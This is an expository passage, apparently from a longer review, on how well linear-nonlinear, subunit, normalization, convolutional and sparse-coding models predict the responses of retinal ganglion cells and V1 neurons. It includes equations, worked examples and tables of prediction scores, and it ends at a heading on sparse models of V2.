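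One of the photographs showed a bright branch against a slightly dark background. On average, the photograph was brighter than the grey shown before it. A uniform disc of the same average brightness lowered the horizontal cell's voltage, as brightening normally does, but the photograph raised it, as if the scene had become darker.

Such patches need not be common. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) note in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* that large areas of natural images are nearly uniform, so rectifying subunits may make no difference there. They should matter at edges and in textures. When Karamanlis and Gollisch flashed photographs at mouse retinas, LN models predicted the responses of some ganglion cells well and failed badly for others.

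### Adding one term for contrast

Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, found a cheap way to include sensitivity to texture. Their model keeps the weighted average brightness *m* from the LN model and adds the local spatial contrast *c*, which is the weighted standard deviation of brightness within the receptive field:

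$$r = f(m + \beta c), \qquad m = \sum_i u_i h_i, \qquad c = \sqrt{\sum_i u_i (h_i - m)^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i* relative to the average, after filtering over time, and the weights $u_i$ describe the receptive field and add up to 1. If half of the field is at 1 and half at −1, then *m* is 0 and *c* is 1. An LN model predicts $f(0)$, the same response as to plain grey, while the new model predicts $f(\beta)$. Once the receptive field is known, the new model has only four numbers left to fit, β and three that set the shape of *f*.

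The benefit depends on the type of cell. The table shows the gains that Sridhar and colleagues found next to the LN correlations that Vystrčilová and colleagues found with the same recordings. The two groups fitted slightly different LN models, so the gains do not apply exactly to these correlations.

| Cell type | LN correlation, noise | LN correlation, film | Gain from contrast term, noise | Gain from contrast term, film |
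|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 0.74 | 0.73 | 9% | 0% |
| OFF parasol | 0.69 | 0.71 | 8% | 5% |
| ON parasol | 0.62 | 0.83 | 17% | 6% |
| Large OFF (mixed types) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 41% | 32% |

Cells with larger receptive fields tended to gain more, which makes sense because a larger field is more likely to contain an edge or some texture. The figures come from only two retinas, though, and sometimes differed between them. For OFF parasol cells under noise, the gain was 16% in one retina and 2% in the other, and the researchers do not know why.

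For every type, the improvement was smaller on the film than on noise. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this to natural films having much less fine detail than white noise, so that average brightness determines more of the response. Sensitivity to texture therefore probably explains only part of why LN models fail on natural scenes in the macaque. Gain control, in which the retina adjusts its sensitivity as the contrast of the scene changes, may also contribute. Pillow and colleagues had already warned that their model lacked gain control and might need it for other stimuli.

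Noise was also the better stimulus for finding the subunits. Sridhar and colleagues blurred the image before measuring its contrast and looked for the amount of blur that gave the best predictions. Under noise, the best blur scale was about 40–50 micrometres, close to the known size of the bipolar cells' branches. Under the film, no amount of blur was clearly best, because there was so little fine detail to remove. Artificial stimuli can therefore be better than natural ones for working out the mechanism.

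### Whether midget cells are linear

Researchers have traditionally considered midget cells nearly linear, and the contrast term supports that view because adding it did not improve predictions of the cells' responses to the film. If that view is right, an LN model may be adequate for a major part of the signal the eye sends to the brain.

Freeman and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Besides the failures of cancellation between cones, they found that, on average across 15 retinas, a subunit model explained 18% more variance than an LN model in OFF midget cells under fine-grained noise. At the moments when the two models disagreed most, the improvement was 92%. For gratings, the improvement rose from 10% when one cycle spanned the whole receptive field to 50% when a cycle covered one or two cones.

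These findings are compatible. A midget cell can have rectifying subunits that ordinary scenes rarely engage, because its receptive field is so small that the light within it is usually almost uniform. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Whether a midget cell counts as linear thus depends on the stimulus, and an LN model's high score on films does not show that the cell computes a weighted sum.

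### Convolutional networks and real interneurons

A more ambitious approach is to fit a convolutional network with several layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position in its input and passes the results through a nonlinear function. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, says that two layers often describe how ganglion cells combine light over space, but natural films seem to require at least three. It also warns that the flexibility of such networks makes them harder to interpret.

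Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024), in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, compared such a network with an LN model in the mouse. They showed isolated retinas short outdoor clips in green and ultraviolet, the colours mouse photoreceptors detect, and tested the models on clips left out of the fitting. Over 3,527 ganglion cells, the network's average correlation with the responses was 0.48 and the LN model's was 0.38. The network did better in all 32 groups of cells, but the groups varied a lot, from 0.32 to 0.79 for the network. Those two groups scored 0.20 and 0.65 with the LN model. (The marmoset correlations are not directly comparable, because the mouse experiment measured calcium signals, not spikes, and repeated each test clip only three times.)

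Höfling and colleagues also used the network to search for the clip that would most excite each model cell. For one cell type, whose function was in dispute, the clip showed green light dimming while ultraviolet light brightened. They then confirmed this preference in real cells of that type. A mouse sees this change when its view shifts from the ground to the sky, so these cells may signal which of the two the animal is looking at.

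McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, had earlier fitted convolutional networks to salamander ganglion cells and predicted their responses to natural scenes better than LN and generalized linear models did. The networks also transferred relatively well between white noise and natural scenes, so the benefit of extra layers was not limited to the type of stimulus used for fitting. One conference reviewer considered this transfer the most interesting result, because poor transfer had been "a glaring weakness of previous models" (NIPS reviews, 2016).

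There is some evidence that the hidden units of layered models correspond to real cells. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted two-stage models to ganglion cells using 40 minutes of responses to white noise. The models predicted spikes 53% better than LN models, and their subunits' properties matched those of bipolar cells, even though the fit used only the ganglion cells' output. For natural scenes, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, report that a three-layer network came close to the limit of accuracy the experiment allowed, and that its internal structure can be interpreted in terms of what real interneurons do.

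Prediction scores alone could not have established this correspondence. Sridhar and colleagues' contrast model, which has no subunits, predicted most cells' responses to noise better than the subunit model they compared it with. They attributed this to the subunit model's greater need for data. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* had more success with subunit models. It used flickering gratings to locate the subunits, and its models outperformed LN models on natural videos for most cell types in marmosets and mice.

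Freeman and colleagues had the same difficulty within a single kind of model. Their fits grouped some cones into shared subunits, but giving every cone its own subunit reduced accuracy by at most 10%. To find out whether the groups were real, they had to compare them with the anatomy of the bipolar cells, which was consistent with the groups.

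## Models of primary visual cortex

By the early 1990s, neuroscientists had a standard set of formulas for V1. They described a simple cell as an oriented filter with a threshold and a complex cell as a sum of squared filter outputs, and they divided both by the activity of nearby cells. Each piece fixes a failure of the single weighted sum. Together they account well for responses to bars and gratings, but responses to natural images turned out to be much harder to explain.

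### Simple cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first described simple cells in the cat in 1959. They called a cell simple if it had separate regions that responded to light and to dark, it added up light within each region, the two kinds of region opposed each other, and a map of the regions predicted its response to other shapes. Carandini and colleagues point out that the last condition makes the definition a little circular. A cell counts as complex if the map fails to predict its responses, so neuroscientists are bound to understand the cells they call simple.

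The usual filter for a simple cell is a Gabor function, a striped patch that fades out towards its edges:

$$w(u, v) = e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2s^2}\,\cos(2\pi f u + \phi)$$

Here *u* is the distance across the stripes and *v* the distance along them. The size of the patch depends on *s* and the width of the stripes on *f*, while changing $\phi$ slides the stripes sideways within the patch. The predicted response is

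$$r = \max(w \cdot x,\ 0)^2$$

This sets negative sums to zero and squares positive ones. Squaring is needed because the weighted sum alone predicts the cell's preferred angle correctly but overestimates its response to other angles. Suppose the sum is 10 for a grating at the preferred angle and 6 for a grating tilted 20 degrees away. A purely linear cell would respond 60% as strongly to the tilted grating. Squaring reduces this to 36%, which is closer to the narrow preferences of real cells. Recordings of the voltage inside simple cells suggest that the input is close to a linear sum and that the sharpening happens when the cell converts voltage into spikes.

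### Complex cells

A complex cell responds to a grating at the right angle wherever the stripes happen to fall. To see why one filter cannot do this, let $\theta$ be the position of the grating's stripes relative to the filter's. The filter's output is then about $A\cos\theta$, where *A* depends on the grating's contrast. Squaring the output makes light and dark bars equivalent, but the result still drops to zero when the stripes move by a quarter of a cycle. The energy model therefore adds a second filter whose stripes are offset by exactly that quarter cycle, so that its output is $A\sin\theta$:

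$$r = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2 = A^2\cos^2\theta + A^2\sin^2\theta = A^2$$

The result measures how strongly the image contains stripes of the right angle and width, regardless of their position.

Good evidence from cats supports this model. Spike-triggered covariance usually recovered two filters from cat complex cells, with stripes about a quarter cycle apart. These filters also predicted each cell's preferred angle to within 3.6 degrees on average. The results in monkeys were more complicated, as some complex cells had additional filters, including suppressive ones that mainly divided the response. For natural images, Carandini and colleagues report that the recovered filters consistently predicted responses better than a single filter did, but still fell far short of the best possible prediction for most cells.

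It isn't clear that simple and complex cells are separate kinds. Many cells fall in between, and the difference may be how well inhibition masks the nonlinear input that both receive.

### Dividing by the activity of other cells

Two further findings do not fit a filter followed by a fixed curve. A V1 cell's response levels off as contrast rises, and a second pattern can suppress the response even if that pattern has no visible effect when shown alone. David Heeger proposed in 1992 that each cell's output is divided by the combined output of cells that look at the same part of the image:

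$$r_i = \frac{\max(w_i \cdot x,\ 0)^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j \max(w_j \cdot x,\ 0)^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets the contrast at which the division starts to limit the response. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and a grating of contrast *c* produces a filter output of *c* and makes the sum in the denominator $c^2$. The response is then $c^2/(1 + c^2)$, which levels off as contrast increases, from 0.5 at a contrast of 1 to 0.99 at a contrast of 10.

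A fixed S-shaped curve could do that too, but it would weaken the cell's preference for one angle at high contrast. For example, suppose a tilted grating gives half the filter output of the preferred one. At a contrast of 10, the curve $L^2/(1 + L^2)$, where *L* is the filter output, gives 0.99 for the preferred grating and 0.96 for the tilted one, so the cell responds almost equally to both. Under normalization, the tilted grating always gets a quarter of the response to the preferred one, because the denominator includes cells of every preferred angle and is the same for both gratings.

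Normalization also explains the suppression. A grating at right angles to the preferred one adds nothing to the cell's own filter output, so an LN model predicts no effect. But the grating drives other cells, which roughly doubles the sum in the denominator. At a contrast of 1, the response falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Heeger originally proposed that the division in his formula came from inhibition by neighbouring cells. By 2005, some of the model's main proponents favoured a different mechanism, in which connections from the thalamus weaken with heavy use. Carandini and colleagues remark that the arithmetic stayed more or less the same. The formula's good predictions had therefore not shown how the cells produce the division.

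### Predictions for natural films

A simple cell's filter predicts responses to photographs more or less accurately depending on whether the photographs move. In an experiment on ferrets that Carandini and colleagues describe, researchers flashed 500 still photographs and compared the cells' responses with a purely linear prediction. The correlation was 0.73 for the best-predicted cell, and the prediction had no very surprising errors.

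David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, used a harder test. They recorded 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that held their gaze still while a film played over each neuron's receptive field. The film imitated the input the neuron would receive if the monkey were looking around a photograph. They fitted two models to each neuron and tested them on film they had not used for fitting.

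One was an LN model applied directly to the pixels. The other, a generalized energy model, first measured how much contrast each frame contained at each angle and stripe width, discarding the positions of the stripes. It then applied a weighted sum and a threshold to those measurements. This made it an LN model too, but one whose input had already been through the nonlinearity needed to model complex cells.

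The change of input made a large difference for some cells. For one apparent complex cell, the pixel model explained 3% of the variance and the energy model explained 37%. For one apparent simple cell, the pixel model explained 29% and the energy model 14%. The energy model was significantly better for 31 neurons and the pixel model for 11. A linear readout can therefore look much better or worse depending on how much nonlinear processing its input has already undergone. A transcoder's input has also been processed nonlinearly, which gives it the same advantage over a model that starts from pixels.

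Averaged over all the neurons, the pixel model explained 13% of the total variance and the energy model 19%. The better-known figures of 21% and 40% include two corrections. The first removes noise in the test responses, as in the scoring formula given earlier. The second estimates how well the model would do with unlimited training data. David and Gallant refitted it to small and large parts of the recordings and extrapolated, using

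$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{\rho^2_{\text{ideal}}} + \frac{B}{T}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the fraction of variance explained after the first correction, *T* is the number of training samples and *B* is a constant measured for each neuron. For one neuron, the score rose from 10% on a single test trial to 18% without test noise and 25% with unlimited data. The extrapolation worked only for the 49 neurons with more than 2,000 samples.

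The 40% is therefore an estimate of the most this kind of model could explain, and no one actually achieved it. This makes the remaining 60% more troubling, because recording for longer and refitting the same model would not have explained it.

Carandini and colleagues disagreed about how serious the gap was between the models and V1's actual responses. Some hoped that known effects such as adaptation would close much of it, though nobody had yet used natural films to test a V1 model that included most of these effects. Bruno Olshausen was less hopeful. In the thalamus, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts, which adding gain control can often correct. In V1, the models missed some bursts completely and predicted others that did not occur.

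### The estimate that 85% of V1 was unexplained

In 2005, Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function remained unexplained. They estimated that experiments had adequately sampled about 40% of V1 neurons, and that models could explain 30–40% of the variance in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. They multiplied the two figures to get 12–16%, which leaves 84–88% unexplained.

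The first fraction is the less certain one. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates that experimenters miss 5–10% of neurons because their spikes are too small to detect, another 5–10% because they do not seem to respond to images, and 50–60% because they fire too rarely. Experimenters find neurons by lowering an electrode into the brain and listening for spikes, so they tend to find the ones that fire often.

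The estimate for rarely firing cells comes from the brain's energy supply, not from a count of them. Spikes use a lot of energy, and calculations of the available energy suggest that neurons in primate cortex average less than one spike per second. Many published studies report much higher rates, even when nothing is on the screen.

The share of cells that experimenters miss depends heavily on the average firing rate. Olshausen assumes that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many cells that fire rarely and a few that fire often. If experimenters miss every cell that fires below 0.9 spikes per second, they miss 59% of the population when the true mean is 1 spike per second and 20% when it is 4.

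The second fraction is firmer because it comes from recordings, including those of David and Gallant, but it depends on the models available at the time. Multiplying the two fractions also assumes that the models explain nothing about the neurons nobody had sampled. If the models explained those neurons as well as the sampled ones, the unexplained share would be 60–70%. The 85% estimate is best read mainly as a measure of how many neurons had not been sampled, and only partly as a measure of how badly the models failed.

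Olshausen and Field also worried about biased stimuli. Bars, spots and gratings are enough to characterize a linear system, but in a nonlinear one, the responses to simple patterns do not determine the responses to their combinations. Testing every combination is infeasible, since even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has $2^{384}$ possible versions, more than $10^{100}$. Olshausen and Field suspected that researchers had built theories, including the division into simple and complex cells, around the results from these simple stimuli.

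They were also concerned about context. By Olshausen's figures, less than 5% of the excitatory input to the main input layer of V1 comes from the thalamus, and most of the rest comes from other cortical neurons. If so, a model whose only input is the image may leave out much of what drives the cell. But some of that influence would vary from trial to trial and count as noise, so the missing context cannot fully explain a low score on explainable variance.

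### Adding layers

Researchers later replaced the hand-designed formulas with convolutional networks. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 166 V1 neurons from two macaques viewing 7,250 natural and computer-generated images. They passed each image through VGG-19, a deep network trained to classify photographs, and predicted each neuron's response from the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. The fifth convolutional layer gave the best predictions, which explained 50% of the explainable variance. This seemed to suggest that V1 neurons perform a fairly deep computation.

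Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, tested this by starting with a deep model and removing parts until the score dropped. They recorded 29,608 neurons in V1 of six mice, using a microscope that detects activity from fluorescence, while showing each mouse 32,440 to 52,868 images. They kept the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to repeated images.

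On these neurons, an LN model explained 0.31 of the explainable variance. A textbook model combining a simple cell and a complex cell, built from the best of 6,720 Gabor filters, explained 0.21. It probably did worse because its filters came from a fixed list, while the LN model could learn a filter of any shape. The table shows the results with convolutional layers, both for Du and colleagues' design and for an earlier one that they fitted to the same recordings.

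| Convolutional layers | Du and colleagues' design | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement over the LN model came from the first convolutional layer, which added 0.30 by replacing one filter with many subunits. A network with only this layer is essentially the subunit model with shared filters. A second layer added 0.10, and everything beyond that added 0.02.

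The two designs differ mainly in how they combine the last layer's outputs. The earlier one predicts each neuron's response from a single location. Du and colleagues' version sums over a region, typically 10 to 25 degrees across in the mouse, and they attribute most of its advantage in shallow networks to this wider pooling. Adding layers to the earlier design partly made up for its narrow pooling, because each layer widens the area that a single location depends on. A researcher who tried only that design would have concluded that a model of V1 needs three or four layers.

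Data mattered as well. The best published score on an earlier mouse dataset, with about 5,000 training images, was 0.44. The earlier design reached 0.68 on the new recordings, so most of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.73 probably came from having more images and cleaner signals. This is consistent with David and Gallant's extrapolation that more data could not fix their energy model, because Du and colleagues used the extra data to fit a richer one.

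For the macaque neurons that Cadena and colleagues had used, models with two and four layers each explained 0.56 of the explainable variance, more than the deeper VGG-based model. The case for stopping at two layers is weaker here than in the mouse. With so few images, the larger models overfitted and needed stronger penalties on their weights, so a small benefit from a third layer could have been missed.

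Modeling V1 thus required more than an LN model but not a deep model, at least for still images. This is a little surprising, because visual signals pass through several stages before they reach V1. The number of layers a model needs evidently doesn't match the number of stages in the brain. Still images may also make V1 look simpler than it is. Natural films seemed to require three layers even in the retina. David and Gallant's 40% was for neurons responding to films, so it is not directly comparable to the macaque score of 0.56.

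Olshausen and Field's worry about sampling also still applies. Imaging favours active cells less than a searching electrode does, but Du and colleagues excluded about half of the neurons they recorded. If we count those neurons as unexplained, as Olshausen and Field did with unsampled cells, the model explains 0.49 × 0.73, or about 36%, of mouse V1. That is probably too harsh, because mouse V1 also carries signals about the animal's behaviour, and many of the excluded cells may respond mainly to something other than pictures.

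### One small model per neuron

Du and colleagues next reduced the number of filters. Sixteen were enough in the first layer, some resembling Gabor functions and others the disc and ring of a ganglion cell's receptive field. The second layer needed many more, about 320 features when one network predicted all the neurons.

The large network needed many second-layer features because different neurons used different ones. Du and colleagues showed this by fitting a separate "minimodel" to each neuron, keeping the 16 first-layer filters fixed and penalizing the use of second-layer features. The minimodels scored as well as the large network, 0.71 in mice and 0.56 in macaques, using an average of only 32 second-layer features per mouse neuron and 7 per macaque neuron. Fitting thousands of neurons together had given almost no advantage over fitting them one at a time, but adding training images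 helped a lot.

Models this small are easier to analyze. Du and colleagues used them to study invariance, the tendency of a neuron to respond similarly to different examples of the same thing. They showed four of the mice 350 crops from each of 16 photographs of textures, after matching the crops' average brightness, contrast and mix of coarse and fine detail. A simple classifier identified the texture from the neurons' responses to a single presentation 53% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Du and colleagues then measured how much of each neuron's response depended on which texture the mouse saw and how much on the particular crop.

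The minimodels reproduced these measurements well, so Du and colleagues computed the same quantity at each step inside them. Invariance stayed low through both layers and rose mainly at the last step, where the model sums its features over space and combines them into one response. This differs from the usual account of visual processing, in which invariance builds up gradually from stage to stage. Neurons that pooled over a wider area were more invariant, as were neurons whose second-layer features were less correlated with one another.

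Du and colleagues infer that the inputs to a real V1 neuron are not very invariant and that the neuron creates the invariance by combining them. The prediction scores don't establish this, because networks with two, three and four layers predicted the mouse neurons almost equally well, and a deeper network might spread the same invariance over more steps. An experiment could settle the question, since fluorescent sensors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, may make it possible to record many of a single neuron's inputs at once. If those inputs already responded alike to different crops of a texture, the minimodel would be wrong about how the neuron becomes invariant, even though it predicts the neuron's responses well.

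## Sparse coding as a theory of visual neurons

Sparse coding starts from photographs, whereas every model described so far starts from recordings of neurons. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, searched for small patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build photographs of nature. The resulting patterns looked much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. Sparse coding therefore offers a reason why a simple cell would have the filter that an LN model only describes.

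### The objective and its two steps

Let *I* be the list of pixel brightnesses in an image. Sparse coding approximates it with a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$, the elements of a dictionary. The dictionary is the same for every image, while the weights $a_i$, called coefficients, change from one image to the next. Training tries to make this cost small:

$$E = \Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\Big(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

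The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, where $\lambda$ sets its weight and $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of coefficient *i*. Olshausen and Field tried several versions of *S*, including $|x|$ and $\log(1 + x^2)$, and got similar results. All of them penalize activity less when it is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. With the logarithm and $\sigma_i = 1$, *S* sums to 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and to 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), although both pairs have the same sum of squares.

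Training alternates between two steps. With the dictionary held fixed, the computer finds the best coefficients for each image by moving downhill on *E*. Each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to

$$b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\, a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i} S'\Big(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

with a factor of two absorbed into $\lambda$. Here $b_i = \phi_i \cdot I$ measures how well the image matches element *i*, and $C_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \phi_j$ measures how much two elements overlap. The middle term makes overlapping elements compete.

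Suppose the dictionary contains $\phi_1$ = (1, 0) and $\phi_2$ = (0.8, 0.6), and the image is exactly $\phi_1$. The image also matches $\phi_2$ fairly well, with $b_2$ = 0.8, so an LN unit with that filter would probably respond. In the sparse code, however, the coefficient of $\phi_2$ is zero. With *S* = $|x|$, $\sigma_i = 1$ and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the coefficient of $\phi_1$ settles at 0.9, which accounts for 0.72 of the 0.8 match with $\phi_2$, and the remaining 0.08 is less than the penalty of 0.1.

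The units in a sparse coding model are therefore not LN units, because each one's response depends on which others are active. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggest that this could explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells. (A sparse autoencoder skips the gradual search and computes all of its coefficients in one pass.)

The other step holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the dictionary:

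$$\Delta \phi_i = \eta\, \big\langle (I - \hat{I})\, a_i \big\rangle$$

Here $\hat{I}$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the angle brackets mean an average over many images. Each element moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that element was active. The algorithm also keeps adjusting the length of each element. Without some control on length, training could lower the penalty just by making every element longer and every coefficient smaller.

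### Why photographs produce edge filters

Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs taken in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to strengthen finer detail, because coarse variations in brightness would otherwise dominate the squared error. The dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches, and nearly all its elements had become small striped patterns, each with a particular angle and stripe width. Together they covered the full range of positions and angles.

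These shapes come from the edges in natural scenes. An edge crosses many pixels, so a code with one coefficient per pixel needs many coefficients to describe it, while a dictionary that contains an edge at the same angle and position needs only one.

Earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that account for the most variance. This method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which cannot reveal an edge. Any two points lie on a line, so it takes at least three to tell whether the image contains a line. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), with a picture of squiggly lines. When they generated a new picture that matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, the lines disappeared. Matching the statistics of 3-by-3 pixel blocks brought the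 local line structure back.

Contours in nature also bend irregularly. Coarse and fine details line up in a straight edge, but only details of similar scale line up in an irregular contour. Olshausen and Field argue that this favours filters that each cover a limited range of scales, as simple cells do.

When Olshausen and Field trained the algorithm on artificial images, each the sum of a few randomly chosen pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used sums of a few gratings, it learned gratings. The edge-like filters it learned from natural scenes therefore reflect the statistics of those scenes, as the theory requires.

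### Comparing the filters with real cells

The 1996 sparse coding result supports the claim that the learned filters resemble receptive fields, though the match was approximate. The filters were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The result does not show that real neurons fire sparsely or that the model can predict how a given neuron will respond, although people often treat it as support for those claims too.

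Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared sparse coding with real neurons in more detail. He measured the receptive fields of 70 simple cells in macaque V1, fitted a Gabor function to each cell and to each unit of a sparse coding model, and calculated how many cycles of the stripes fit within the patch. The vast majority of the model's units had more stripes than the real cells. The model also produced almost none of the blob-shaped receptive fields that are common in macaque V1 and have little preference for any angle.

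Independent component analysis, a closely related method that looks for statistically independent coefficients, failed in the same ways. It had done better in an earlier comparison, van Hateren and van der Schaaf's *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998). The filters in that study matched simple cells well in length, ratio of length to width, and how narrowly they were tuned to angle and stripe width, but not in which stripe widths they preferred.

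Ringach did not think his results refuted sparse coding. The learned shapes depend on which images researchers choose, how they filter them and which algorithm they use, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. He made his measurements public as a benchmark, and later models matched them more closely. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports a network that reproduces the full diversity of simple-cell shapes. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance, because the theory allows many variants and researchers already knew which shapes they needed.

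Changing what an animal sees is a better test. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on input that imitated six abnormal rearing conditions from earlier animal experiments. All three models reproduced the changes seen in the animals' receptive fields. This supports the idea that receptive fields adapt to the statistics of what the animal sees. But because the three models did about equally well, the result gives little evidence about which objective the brain follows.

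Objectives other than sparseness can also produce oriented filters. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (2016) finds that the variety of learned shapes depends mainly on the input statistics and little on the model's exact nonlinearity. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify objects in photographs. The early layers developed oriented filters when they had many more units than the image had pixels, and filters shaped like discs with rings, as in ganglion cells, when they had very few units. A receptive field that looks like a sparse coding filter is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is doing sparse coding.

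### Whether V1 neurons fire sparsely

Population sparseness is high when only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image, and lifetime sparseness is high when each neuron responds strongly to only a few images. If every neuron fired only at the same one image, lifetime sparseness would be as high as possible and population sparseness would be zero. The penalty in the sparse coding objective applies to the coefficients for a single image, so it more closely matches population sparseness. Lifetime sparseness is much easier to measure, because an experimenter can record one neuron at a time.

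Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), measured it in 61 V1 neurons of two awake macaques. They showed films of simulated natural viewing, like David and Gallant's, and computed

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{1 - (\text{mean response})^2 / (\text{mean squared response})}{1 - 1/n}$$

where *n* is the number of film frames. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Exponentially distributed responses, with many weak ones and a few strong ones, score about 0.5.

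When the film covered only the receptive field, the average sparseness score was 0.41. It rose to 0.52 when the film was twice as wide and to about 0.6 when it was three or four times as wide. The wider film also made different neurons' responses less alike. Competition between overlapping dictionary elements should produce roughly these results, since a wider image activates more competing elements. But dividing each neuron's response by the activity of nearby cells, a mechanism neuroscientists had proposed for other reasons, could have a similar effect. In the 22 neurons tested, sequences of random gratings gave about the same sparseness as natural films, so the sparse responses were not specific to natural scenes.

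A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own, because any selective neuron fires sparsely, including an LN neuron with a high threshold. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) therefore tested whether sparseness changes in the direction the theory predicts.

They expected the code to become sparser as a young animal's visual system adapts to natural scenes, but it became less sparse with age in 15 ferrets aged from about 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. They also expected anaesthesia to make the code less sparse, because it disrupts the connections within the cortex through which neurons would compete, but deeper anaesthesia made the code sparser in three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods. All three of their measures, which covered lifetime and population sparseness, gave the same result in each experiment.

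In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) give a good reply to the ferret result. They ran Olshausen and Field's original program and changed only the size of the random patterns in the starting dictionary. The code became sparser during learning when the starting patterns were large, as expected, but less sparse when they were small. Small patterns need large coefficients to reconstruct an image, and the penalty on large coefficients shuts many units off, so the code starts out sparser than it ends up. A ferret's visual cortex might also start out that way.

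This reply is about learning, so it does not address the rat results. Anaesthesia also lowers firing rates, which might by itself raise sparseness. But sparseness also rose on the one measure of the three that is unaffected by adding the same amount to all rates or multiplying them by the same factor. A stronger defence of sparse coding would question whether anaesthesia affects the cortex in the same way that weakening the competition affects the model. There is good evidence that V1 fires fairly sparsely, but only weak evidence that it maximizes sparseness.

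### Using a sparse dictionary to predict responses

Sparse coding yields a population of filters but doesn't match them to individual neurons. To predict a particular neuron's responses, researchers still have to fit parameters to recordings of that neuron.

Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2021), used a sparse dictionary as the fixed first layer of such a model. Their data came from 1,413 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses. They learned a dictionary from natural photographs, used 24 of its elements as the filters of a one-layer convolutional network, and fitted only the weights that combine the filters' outputs. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual responses for one monkey.

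| Filters in the first layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 24 from the sparse dictionary | 0.453 |
| 24 Gabor functions | 0.377 |
| Gabor functions plus three disc-and-ring filters | 0.395 |
| 4 fitted to each neuron | 0.414 |
| 9 fitted to each neuron | 0.448 |

The sparse dictionary model matched the best model with fitted filters, which had nine filters and twice as many adjustable parameters. The model with four fitted filters had as many parameters as the sparse dictionary model. Halving the training set reduced the sparse dictionary model's score by 3%, compared with 8% for the model with nine fitted filters.

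The sparse dictionary beat the Gabor functions by more on neurons that no simple bar or edge could drive above half of their maximum response. For these neurons, the correlation was 0.408 with the dictionary and 0.319 with the Gabor functions, compared with 0.424 and 0.389 for the other neurons. Dictionaries learned with many overlapping elements contain corners, curves and crosses as well as stripes, which probably explains the difference. But the test patterns contained the same shapes. When Wu, Rockwell and colleagues fitted their models to one monkey's responses to natural images, the dictionary's advantage no longer differed between the two groups of neurons. They suggest that there may have been too few natural images, or that the test patterns may have biased the original result.

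This study supports sparse dictionaries as a useful starting point for a model, but it does not test sparse coding as a theory of how V1 works. The fitted models had no competition between elements and no penalty on the number of active elements. Random selections of 24 elements from a pool of 35 also predicted the neurons about equally well. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues conclude that the elements span the space of a neuron's components better than the alternatives, but warn against treating the elements as the components themselves.

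### Sparse models of V2

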